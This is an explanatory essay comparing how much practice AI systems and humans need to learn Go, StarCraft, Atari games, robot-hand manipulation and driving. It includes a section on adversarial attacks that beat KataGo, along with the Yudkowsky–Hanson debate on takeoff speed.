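The argument's own assumption about human practice implies a ratio of 570 for the league and 48 for one agent. A ratio above 2,500 is still plausible, but only with a more realistic human figure and the whole league's experience. For a single agent, it would require a person to reach the same level in under 3,900 hours. The LessWrong post says people become competitive in "well under a year of play", but doesn't define competitive or cite evidence. A year of continuous play is 8,766 hours, so "well under a year" could mean more or less than 3,900 hours.

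The argument's other point is that a StarCraft player must adapt to opponents who change their strategy. AlphaStar did not learn from its matches against people, because its network stayed fixed after training. A person who played it repeatedly could look for a weakness and keep exploiting it.

MaNa's rematch is the best-known example. In January 2019, after his 0–5 defeat, he beat a new version of AlphaStar by exploiting its poor handling of its units. But this was one game against a different agent, which had to use a camera and had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa attributes the loss mainly to the camera and the short training, noting that agents with about that much training had lost 94% of their games against the ones that beat MaNa. DeepMind's internal ratings had still put the camera version almost level with the earlier one and well above both professionals. Those ratings came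 from games between agents, and evidently did not predict how the camera version would do against MaNa.

The October results leave the question open as well. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so it reached the top 0.15% against opponents who mostly didn't know they were playing it. Vinyals and colleagues say that their test did not directly measure how well it would do against opponents who played it repeatedly. Players who thought they had met it online posted games in which it trapped itself behind its own buildings or kept to a failing plan. MaNa, too, said he could still spot weaknesses.

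A few weeks before the test, Blizzard changed the set of maps in use. DeepMind limited AlphaStar to the four it already knew instead of retraining it, while human players had to learn the new ones as they went.

A developer can still respond quickly despite a high experience ratio. One agent in the October league gained about 25 years of play a day, so retraining could take days if the league could reproduce the new strategy or map. A new map is easy to load into a simulator, but a trick that a person has just invented is harder to reproduce, because the developer may have only a handful of games that show it and the league's agents might not discover it on their own.

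## AlphaGo Zero: three days or millions of games

In DeepMind's tests, AlphaStar played very badly when it trained without human games. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained without any. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and can capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Both players see the whole board and nothing depends on chance, so a computer can simulate the game exactly.

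### From random moves to superhuman play

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports two training runs, both starting from random moves. The shorter run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games of self-play. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was rated higher than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months before beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. At 72 hours, DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games.

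The longer run used a larger network and produced 29 million games in about 40 days. The resulting system won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's to copy the moves of strong human players. This network was much stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, was beating it within 24 hours.

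### Converting games to years

AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds per move. Assuming an average of 200 moves, a game took about 80 seconds. People play much more slowly. In the Lee Sedol match, each player had two hours, so a game could last four hours or more.

| Assumed length of a game | 4.9 million games | 29 million games |
|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds | 12 years | 74 years |
| 1 hour | 560 years | 3,300 years |
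| 4 hours | 2,200 years | 13,200 years |

The same three days of training can therefore count as 12 or 2,200 years of experience. The one-hour figure is probably closest to the time a person would need, since people play many of their practice games faster than championship games.

A professional's total number of games is also uncertain. Someone who played five games a day for ten years would have played about 18,000. If AlphaGo Zero produced games at a steady rate, it had played about 2.5 million when it passed AlphaGo Lee, so its experience ratio in games would be about 130. The ratio in hours is the same if each game counts as one hour for both the person and the machine, but it falls to about 3 if the machine's games count as 80 seconds each.

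### What a game contains

Counting games also leaves out most of the work that went into them. AlphaGo Zero chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which examines possible continuations before each move. It ran 1,600 simulations per move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of possible moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. At each step, it takes the move with the highest value of:

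Q + c × P × √T ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average result the search has estimated for the move so far, and P is the probability the network initially gave the move. N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, T is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. A move can therefore score highly because its average result is good, or because the network gave it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it.

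When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates which moves look promising and who will probably win. The search adds the estimate of who will win to the average for every move that led to the position, which steers later simulations towards better moves. After 1,600 simulations, the system chooses a move based on how often the search tried each one.

The network then learns to predict the search's move probabilities and the winner of the game. In effect, it learns to approximate in one pass what the search computed with 1,600 simulations. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

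At 200 moves a game, one game involves about 320,000 simulations. The three-day run would have involved about 1.6 trillion, compared with around a billion moves played. Search also made the system much stronger after training. The final system was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

Whether the simulated positions count as experience depends on the purpose of the comparison. People also imagine moves before they play, though far fewer, and nobody counts those moves as extra practice. But AlphaGo Zero's search used the exact rules of Go, so its simulated positions were as accurate as real ones.

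Byrnes considers a similar question about AlphaZero, the more general successor that *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced for chess, shogi and Go. He puts its training at 40 million games. He argues that this number would still be important for understanding the system even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head". That seems right for judging how much practice the learning method needs, but the 100 games would matter more for judging whether the method could work on a task where real attempts are scarce.

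### KataGo: similar games, far less computing

The open-source Go program KataGo shows how misleading a count of games can be. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's re-creation of AlphaZero. ELF OpenGo trained on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks, or about 74 GPU-years. KataGo became slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is about one-fiftieth as much GPU time.

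KataGo played 4.2 million games in that time, close to the 4.9 million that AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. Its training also took slightly longer than ELF OpenGo's. Neither the number of games nor the number of days shows how much computing KataGo saved.

Much of the saving came from using less computation per game. KataGo searched carefully on only a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, averaging 225 simulations a move early in training and 400 later, compared with 1,600 for AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo. It also began with a small network and enlarged it in stages, so the early games took little computation.

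KataGo also learned more from each finished game. Besides the winner, its network had to predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board. If KataGo lost because it had misjudged one corner, these extra predictions showed where the mistake was, which the result alone could not. Without these predictions, KataGo took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength in shorter test runs.

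Some of these methods may not work as well in other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest precedent, but cautions that chess may need a different split of computing between finishing more games and searching more positions.

### What Go showed about takeoff

Go programs took far longer to reach superhuman level than either training run lasted. AI Impacts estimates that they took more than 30 years to get there from beginner level, which they reached some time before 1987, with superhuman play arriving in 2017. The start date is uncertain because early programs rarely played in tournaments and had no ratings, so the estimate relies on informed guesses about their strength. Most of those years passed before programs could challenge professionals. AlphaGo first beat a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015, and within two years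 DeepMind had a system far beyond any human player.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, took this as evidence for a fast takeoff. He had previously debated the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a scenario in which a single AI system rapidly overtakes the rest of the world. According to *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017), Hanson expected accumulated human knowledge to slow such a system down, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better as a result. Yudkowsky also understood Hanson to expect progress to depend on components from many companies, whereas AlphaGo Zero had a simple design from a single laboratory. It had also improved this quickly without redesigning itself, the process on which Yudkowsky had based most of his case.

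Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, but replied that people had the same closed system and still needed centuries.

Hanson accepted that AlphaGo Zero was a valuable new tool, but did not think people could infer much from it about general intelligence. Computer scientists already had many simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He expected an AI that could do most of the work in an economy to need a complicated combination of such tools, so discovering one more was weak evidence for either side. In an earlier exchange about Go on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he had argued that large single advances are rare and that most innovation comes from detailed practice.

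Counting games weakens Yudkowsky's comparison between three days and several centuries, which sets one training run against the history of a whole culture. Silver and colleagues attribute human knowledge of Go to "millions of games played over thousands of years", and AlphaGo Zero also needed millions of games. The human figure is loose and the true number may be far higher, but many of those games probably added nothing to what players knew. Much of AlphaGo Zero's advantage in speed came from playing short games in parallel. To finish 4.9 million games of 80 seconds each in three days, it had to play about 1,500 at once.

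Yudkowsky's broader point still holds after this correction, but only for tasks that a developer can run quickly in many copies. If each game had taken an hour, the games would have taken about four and a half months on the same 1,500 boards, and 560 years on a single board. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which needed three hours of training to surpass every human at chess, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have taken two decades to develop because each stage requires field trials.

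Hanson's main argument is about how many different abilities a general system must combine. The number of games AlphaGo Zero played has little bearing on it, because millions of games of Go produce only one of those abilities. AlphaZero is better evidence against him because the same method also succeeded at chess and shogi, although it needed a separate training run for each game.

KataGo gives Hanson some support. Yudkowsky had suggested that other groups might lack the chips or expertise to build an AlphaGo Zero, but Wu surpassed a major re-creation of it within about two years using fewer than 30 GPUs. But DeepMind had published its method, so this doesn't show how long a secret lead would have lasted. Wu also found that knowledge of Go still helped. Without its Go-specific inputs and shortcuts, KataGo took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength in the test runs.

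### A weakness that self-play missed

KataGo continued to train after 2019, and by 2022 its strongest network had used over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as many as the original run. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat it. Their attacker used about 14% as much computing as KataGo and won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. KataGo was searching 4,096 positions a move, which they estimated made it much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions a move, yet it played Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs.

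The attacker won by letting KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones. It then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy by studying its games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy.

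KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions where the attack was under way. This protected KataGo against the original attacker but not against retrained ones. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues with later ones from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research group FAR.AI. The attackers differ, so the rows don't measure a steady trend.

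| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence, training KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds, much as AlphaStar's main agents trained against exploiters. A new attacker then beat the defended KataGo in 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move. The attacker used less than 5% as much computing as the defended system and still relied on a version of the ring. People find different versions of the ring about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn to defend against each one almost separately.

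Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Players have used the ring attack against several of them, and Wang and colleagues cite separate work in which an attacker won 65% of games against a private replica of AlphaZero. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still points to KataGo's vulnerability, and examines programs that prove the correct answer to a Go problem instead of estimating it. It also notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, a capturing pattern that people learn as novices. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late in training, after many ideas that are more advanced.

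Tseng and colleagues tested whether the type of neural network caused the vulnerability by training a Go program with a different type, but that program was vulnerable too. They now suspect self-play itself. A system that only plays opponents of its own strength and style gains little from exploring unusual positions, so it can play millions of games without learning how to handle a ring.

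## Atari: from weeks of play to two hours

AlphaGo Zero could search ahead because its developers gave it the exact rules of Go. An Atari agent usually receives only the screen image and the score, so it has to learn what its actions do. Atari games became a common test of whether a system can learn from little experience. In 2015 a well-known agent needed about 38 days of play per game to come close to a human tester on a typical game, and by 2021 another agent needed only two hours.

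### DQN and the human tester

DeepMind published the 2015 agent, DQN, in *Nature*. Its neural network takes in recent screens and estimates, for each possible action, how much reward will follow. DQN usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one so that it keeps exploring. It then adjusts its estimate for the action towards a target:

target = reward + γ × highest estimate for the next screen

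The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less. The first estimates are very inaccurate, but each update also uses the reward the game actually gave. Over many updates, actions that lead to a reward several steps later get high estimates too.

DQN also used experience replay, which Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* calls critical because performance fell severely without it. According to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026), DQN made only one training update for every four actions, while a more recent agent called BBF works best with eight updates per action.

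DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) puts this at around 925 hours, or 38.5 days, of play. The human scores used for comparison came from a professional games tester who had about two hours of practice on each game, so DQN had roughly 460 times as much.

Researchers put the games on a common scale by comparing each score with random play and with the tester:

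human-normalised score = (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

A score of 100% equals the tester's. On 26 games that later became a standard test, DQN averaged 220%, but its median was 96%, so it fell short of the tester on at least half of them. The experience ratio is at least 460 for the games where DQN fell short, and less than 460 for those where it passed the tester partway through training.

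The tester's two hours also don't include the other games a professional has played. Feigenbaum and colleagues call the 100% level "average human performance", but *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes the same reference scores, taken from the DQN paper, as professional.

### How quickly newcomers learn

A later experiment measured how people learn Atari games from the start. Researchers recruited participants online and gave each of them one unfamiliar game to play for at least 15 minutes. Seventy-one people played Frostbite, 19 played Amidar, 19 played Stargunner, and 18 played Venture. The instructions covered only which keys to use, so players had to work out everything else.

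The researchers compared these players with DDQN, an improved version of DQN, at up to 920 hours of play. In Frostbite, Amidar and Stargunner, people improved faster than DDQN at each level of skill, which a better starting point alone would not produce. Prior knowledge could still explain some of the difference, since someone who understands what the objects in a game are for can also learn more from each mistake.

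Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, became a particular challenge for machine learning because people did so much better at it than DDQN. More broadly, Tsividis and colleagues say that people learn to play competently in a few minutes, while systems like DQN need tens or hundreds of hours. They count play as competent if it scores much better than random and makes progress that carries over to changed versions of the game board, which is a lower standard than matching a professional tester.

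### A two-hour limit

The Atari 100k test allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or about 1 hour and 51 minutes of play. DQN used 500 times as many frames. The test gives the agent about as much practice as the human tester had, which keeps the experience ratio near one, so it measures the difference in skill instead.

The 26 games are a favourable selection. As Feigenbaum and colleagues note, the test uses games that do not require advanced exploration or memory.

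Ye and colleagues' system, EfficientZero, was the first to beat the tester on both averages within this limit, with a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0%. Its mean was slightly lower than DQN's and its median slightly higher. If the two systems count as equally skilled, the play required fell by a factor of 500 in about six years, equivalent to halving every eight months. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a large experience ratio can shrink quickly once researchers try to reduce it.

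### How EfficientZero learns from so little play

EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns a world model instead of starting with the rules. It works in three steps.

1. **Learn a world model.** One network converts recent screens into a compact list of numbers, called a state. Another takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state and the reward. Further outputs estimate which actions are promising and how much reward lies ahead.
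2. **Search inside it.** Before each action, the system runs 50 simulations with the same kind of tree search as AlphaGo Zero. Each simulated step comes from the learned model, so mistakes accumulate as the search looks further ahead.
3. **Re-analyse old play.** Stored play records the choices of an earlier, weaker version. EfficientZero searches again from the stored positions with its current network, then trains on the better choices that this search finds. It does so for 99% of the choices it trains on.

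MuZero already had versions of all three steps, yet with two hours of play it reached a mean of 56% and a median of 23%. Ye and colleagues found three causes and changed the method to address each.

First, the reward is a single number, often zero, so it gives the world model little to learn from. EfficientZero also compares the state it predicted with the state it computes from the actual next screen. Each state contains at least several hundred numbers, so every step of play gives much more information about the model's errors.

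The second change concerns the timing of rewards. In Pong, a player can see well in advance that a motionless paddle will miss the ball, but not the exact frame on which the point will be lost. MuZero predicts the reward at each step, while EfficientZero predicts the total over several steps, which is easier and is enough for the search.

The third change corrects the value estimates from old play. To judge a stored position, MuZero adds up the rewards that followed it, but those rewards reflect the older version's choices. EfficientZero uses this target instead:

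target = u₀ + γu₁ + … + γˡ⁻¹uₗ₋₁ + γˡV

The u terms are the recorded rewards from the first l steps, and V is the value that a fresh search assigns to the position reached after those steps. l is smaller for older play, so the target relies less on what the earlier version did. OpenAI Five had gained little from reusing its play, partly because old data was misleading, and this correction addresses the same problem.

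Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn to measure its effect:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without comparing predicted and actual states | 88% | 34% |
| Without predicting total reward | 148% | 55% |
| Without correcting for old play | 147% | 84% |

Weakening the world model's training reduces performance the most. When Ye and colleagues tried to reconstruct screens from predicted states, they got recognisable pictures from the full system but not from the version without the state comparison.

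### Why the mean score is misleading

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, improved the search and extended the method to tasks with continuous movements, such as controlling a simulated robot. On Atari 100k they report a mean of 242.8% and a median of 128.6%, and describe the performance as "super-human". Yet their system beat the tester on only 15 of the 26 games, one more than the original. These are some of its best and worst results:

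| Game | Random play | Human tester | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 1,383% |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 1,244% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 118% |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,136 | 25% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

In Breakout, the tester scored only 29 points more than random play, so an agent that gains 400 points gets an enormous percentage. A single result like this can offset a dozen failures. The five highest scores in the full table provide about two-thirds of the total, and the other 21 games average 108%. If no game could count for more than 100%, the mean would be about 66%. (The scores for individual games average about 268% rather than the stated 243%, but the pattern is the same either way.)

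The median is better, but it also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. A score of 0.1% in Private Eye affects the median no differently than a score of 99% would. An experience ratio near one is therefore fair for some of these games, but two hours was not enough for the 11 games that EfficientZero V2 lost, and this test doesn't show the true ratio for them.

In many of the failures, the agent struggles to find a first reward. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only after reaching the other side. According to *DyMoDreamer* (2025), an agent choosing random actions will almost certainly never score within the limit. A world model cannot help much until the agent has experienced a reward to learn from. The original EfficientZero did score 21.8 in Freeway, so the newer system's better averages do not mean it was better at every game.

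The tester is also far below the top of the human range. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that human world records average 123,000% on the scale that puts the tester at 100%. LBC, a strong agent trained without the two-hour limit, averages 11,236% on that scale. It reaches 76.67% on a measure that uses world records as the standard and limits the effect of extreme scores. Fan and colleagues beat 22 world records with the same 200 million frames per game (38 days of play) that DQN used, which suggests that the field had become much better at learning from that amount of play.

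### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the best system on Atari 100k. Several newer methods have lower averages but don't search before each action. DyMoDreamer, for example, has a mean of 156.6% and a median of 71.3%. The method in *NASDAQ* (2026) is still uneven across games. It scores 75 in Boxing, where the tester scored 12, but only 13 in Freeway, where the tester scored 30.

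*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) trains one model on many games, which is harder than training a separate model for each. The model scores 110.4%. Training took about three and a half hours per game, roughly twice as long as the play would take at normal speed. When researchers limit experience, training can take longer than the play itself, whereas OpenAI Five fitted centuries of play into each day of training.

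Feigenbaum and colleagues also used more computing to save experience. They trained five copies of BBF, which has no world model to plan with. The copies average their estimates of each action's value, and the average is less noisy than any one estimate. Averaging raised the score from 84% to 96%, but training took about eight times as much GPU time. Making BBF's network five times wider instead took 14 times as much GPU time and lowered the score to 72%.

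Those percentages are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and so reduce the effect of games like Breakout. EfficientZero V2's interquartile mean across individual games is about 130%. The comparison is rough because Feigenbaum and colleagues averaged over separate training runs and, to save computing, used fewer updates per action than BBF's best setting. Even so, it doesn't suggest that the 2026 system overtook the 2024 one.

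### Does imagined play count as experience?

EfficientZero's two hours include only what happened in the actual game. Its published settings allow a rough count of everything else. It made 120,000 updates with 256 stored positions in each, so it started from each of its 100,000 moments of play about 307 times on average. It also ran 50 simulations for nearly every sampled position, and each simulation adds one imagined step. The table converts these totals to hours at the normal speed of the game:

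| What counts | EfficientZero | Ratio to the tester's two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Actual play | 1.85 hours | About 1 |
| Stored play, counted each time it is used | About 570 hours | About 280 |
| Imagined steps during re-analysis | At least 28,000 hours | At least 14,000 |

The last figure is more than three years of continuous play, and it is a minimum because the system also searches to correct its value estimates. By this count, EfficientZero looks much more like the systems that practised for years, except that most of its practice took place in a simulator it built from two hours of play.

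Byrnes thinks comparisons between people and machines should include such practice, because a person who replays a memory or imagines a game of chess is not paying much attention to the outside world. For people, mental practice replaces sensory experience instead of adding to it. A machine can imagine years of play while little time passes in the actual game, so leaving those years out hides a difference in how people and machines learn. Byrnes calls methods like EfficientZero's "somewhat off-topic" for this comparison.

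The objection depends on how much people imagine without noticing. One commenter asked Byrnes whether the brain might run simulations that are mostly subconscious and much faster than real events. If so, the tester's two hours would include a lot of uncounted practice too. Byrnes did not find this plausible. Neither side offered a measurement, so only one row in the table's human column is reliable.

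The first row matters most to a developer who wants to train a robot. Wang and colleagues point out that gathering real-world data is slow and expensive, and that some everyday tasks are hard to simulate. Ye and colleagues make the same case for healthcare and robotics. More computing power can produce more imagined practice but not more patients. Byrnes accepts that these methods are important when computing is plentiful and data is strictly limited.

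Dreamer 4, a 2025 system for the building game Minecraft, takes this furthest. According to the LessWrong post that Byrnes was answering, it learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It then learned to obtain diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, by practising inside that model rather than in the game itself. The model learned most of its ability to predict what an action would do even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours were labelled with the keys the players pressed.

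Its count of real interaction is therefore zero, but that count leaves out the 2,500 hours that people had played for it, much as they had supplied AlphaStar's first games. Imagined practice is also useful only where the world model is accurate, and a model trained on two hours of Private Eye cannot predict what is in rooms the agent never reached.

### What people know before they start

Both totals would be larger if they included imagined play for the machine and prior knowledge for the person, whether from evolution or from years of living among objects.

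Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much this knowledge helps by stopping players from using it. They took a simple platform game with ladders, spikes, monsters and a key, and changed its appearance but not the underlying task. Some versions replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks. Others added distracting blocks, disguised which surfaces a player could stand on, made similar things look different, or turned the game on its side.

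Most of these changes slowed people considerably. When the researchers hid the main visual cues about objects all at once, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. Removing similar cues from a smaller, related game had little effect on a reinforcement learning agent, because it had never relied on them, though it did slow down when similar things no longer looked alike.

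Visual familiarity thus gave people at least a tenfold advantage in this game. Dividing 460 by ten and attributing the remaining factor of 46 to the other differences between people and DQN would be wrong, because the games were different. Even the most disguised version also left people with useful knowledge, such as that objects continue to exist and that pressing a key should move something, and nobody can test a person who lacks all such knowledge.

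Tsividis and colleagues took the opposite approach with EMPA, the agent to which they gave built-in assumptions about objects and goals. On roughly two-thirds of their 90 simple games, it learned more efficiently than people. It starts with a language for describing games in terms of objects, movements, collisions and goals. As it plays, it looks for the description that best explains what it has seen:

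probability of a description, given the play so far ∝ probability of that play under the description × prior probability of the description

With only ten kinds of object, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. EMPA narrows them down by causing informative events. For example, if it has never observed two kinds of object touching, it plans a way to bring them together and observes the result. It also tests its plans by simulating their results under its current hypothesis about the game, so it too relies on a world model.

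EMPA needed its deliberate exploration as well as its world model. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced that exploration with random actions, EMPA failed badly in many games, including those where the player must find a key before opening a door. The same difficulty kept EfficientZero V2 scoring zero in Freeway. People usually finished the 90 games within 1,000 actions, at which point DDQN and similar systems were still acting at random.

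One reader of the LessWrong post objected that EMPA is not a deep learning system, so it cannot explain why deep learning needs so much data. Another replied that EMPA is still relevant, because ordinary learning methods match people once they have suitable prior knowledge, and people become much slower when their own knowledge stops applying. On this view, much of the human advantage comes from what people already know rather than from a better way of learning the game.

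The reply is persuasive for these 90 games, but EMPA had another advantage besides not having to interpret a picture. It described the games using part of the language they were written in, so the correct description was always among the possibilities it considered. A person facing a new game has no such guarantee, and neither does a machine that has to learn its prior knowledge from data.

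## Robot hands and driving: practice in the physical world

An Atari agent learns and is tested in the same software. A robot's control program can practise in a simulator, but it then has to work on a physical machine, which never behaves exactly as the simulation did. It can also practise on the machine itself, but physical trials are slow and parts break. OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation, while self-driving companies combine simulation with millions of miles on the road.

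### A hundred years to turn a block

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a network to control a five-fingered robot hand. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to a target orientation, and then received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or completed 50 rotations in a row.

The team's 384 computers produced about two years of simulated practice per hour. In the basic simulator, the network learned to turn the block after about three years of practice, which took an hour and a half. But that simulator was wrong in many ways. For example, it applied force directly to the joints, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons. On the real hand, the network managed a median of zero rotations.

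The remedy was domain randomisation, which means training across many versions of the simulator. For each attempt, the simulator drew new values for properties such as friction, gravity, and the block's size and weight. It also added delays, sensor noise and small random pushes. A network can't succeed in all the versions by exploiting the errors of one, and if they vary widely enough, the real hand behaves like one more version.

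The network also had a memory, so it could identify which version it was in and adjust. After five seconds of handling a simulated block, its internal state correctly indicated 80% of the time whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Controllers without memory did much worse on the real hand, with medians of 3 and 3.5 rotations.

With full randomisation, the network needed about 100 years of practice, or 50 hours of real time, to do as well in simulation as it had after three years in the basic version. On the real hand, it then achieved a median of 13 rotations in a row over ten trials, which ranged from 1 to 50. The median in simulation was 50, so the simulator still differed from the real hand in ways that affected performance. About 97 of the 100 years were needed to make the skill robust enough to transfer to the real hand, a step that Go and Dota programs don't require.

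### Thirteen thousand years for a Rubik's cube

A year later, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reported roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months. As with OpenAI Five, the team kept changing the simulator and the network during training, so a run without those changes might have needed less practice.

Choosing the random ranges by hand had taken months of tuning, so the team automated it. Training began in a single simulation matched to measurements of the real hand. The program then repeatedly set one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tested the network there. It widened the range if the average result was above an upper threshold and narrowed it if the result was below a lower one. By the end, the simulated cube ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres wide, and gravity ranged from about 60%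 to 140% of its normal strength.

For the final test, the hand had to scramble a solved cube, which is as difficult as solving a scrambled one. The sequence had 43 steps, made up of 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. Each version had ten attempts.

| Version | Completed at least half | Completed all |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks of training | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 0% | 0% |
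| Automatic ranges, several months | 60% | 20% |
| The same network, using cameras alone | 20% | 0% |

The 20% therefore represents two successes. In the first three rows, sensors inside the cube reported the angle of each face. A conventional program chose the moves, and the network only had to carry them out.

Results on the earlier block task show more clearly that the kind of practice mattered as well as the amount. Akkaya and colleagues trained one network with hand-set ranges and another with automatic ranges, for the same two weeks at the same scale. On the real hand, the first achieved a median of 1 rotation and the second 11.5. When they retested the 2018 network, which had a hundred years of varied practice, its median had fallen from 13 to 2, presumably because they had since changed the physical setup.

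An experience ratio is hard to calculate for these tasks because an adult can turn a block at the first attempt. One estimate, generous to the machine, counts every waking hour of a ten-year-old's life as practice, or about 51,000 hours at 14 a day. By that count, the machine needed about 17 times as much experience as the child for the block and over 2,000 times as much for the cube. Both ratios understate the gap, because the child learned far more than how to handle blocks in those hours and would drop the cube less often.

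Researchers still use randomisation to transfer skills from simulation to a real machine without practice on that machine. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025), for instance, multiplies the simulated stiffness and damping of a robot's joints by random factors between 0.3 and 3.

### How many years have self-driving cars driven?

A learner driver needs very little practice by comparison. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates about 20 hours in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. The figure in the discussion between Byrnes and the LessWrong author is 30 hours, and an upper estimate of 50 allows for slower learners.

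Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reports 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. Tesla's much larger total comes mainly from customers' cars, in which a person supervises the system and can take over. Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026) reports that Tesla's safety page showed more than 10 billion supervised miles on 4 May.

The table assumes that a typical driver covers 13,500 miles a year and that the cars average 30 miles an hour. Both are round figures, and a different average speed would change the last two columns in proportion.

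| Fleet | Miles | Driver-years | Years of non-stop driving | Ratio to 20–50 hours of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, no driver | 271 million | 20,000 | 1,000 | 180,000–450,000 |
| Tesla, supervised | 10 billion | 740,000 | 38,000 | 7–17 million |

Waymo describes its total as over 300 human lifetimes of driving. At 13,500 miles a year, each lifetime would include up to 67 years of driving, which is reasonable. In machine years, Tesla's fleet has driven almost as long as OpenAI Five played Dota.

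But these totals count miles driven in service and leave out the training that came before. Waymo's cars could already drive without a person when the count of 271 million miles began. The service miles do help improve the system, though a mile in which nothing unusual happens probably teaches it very little. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI "critic" that looks for bad driving in millions of road miles a week, which leaves engineers free to work on the hardest cases.

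Tesla's figure is more closely connected to training. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said safe unsupervised driving at scale may need roughly 10 billion miles of training data. But Tesla may not have trained on every supervised mile, and the 8.4 billion total doesn't show how many it used.

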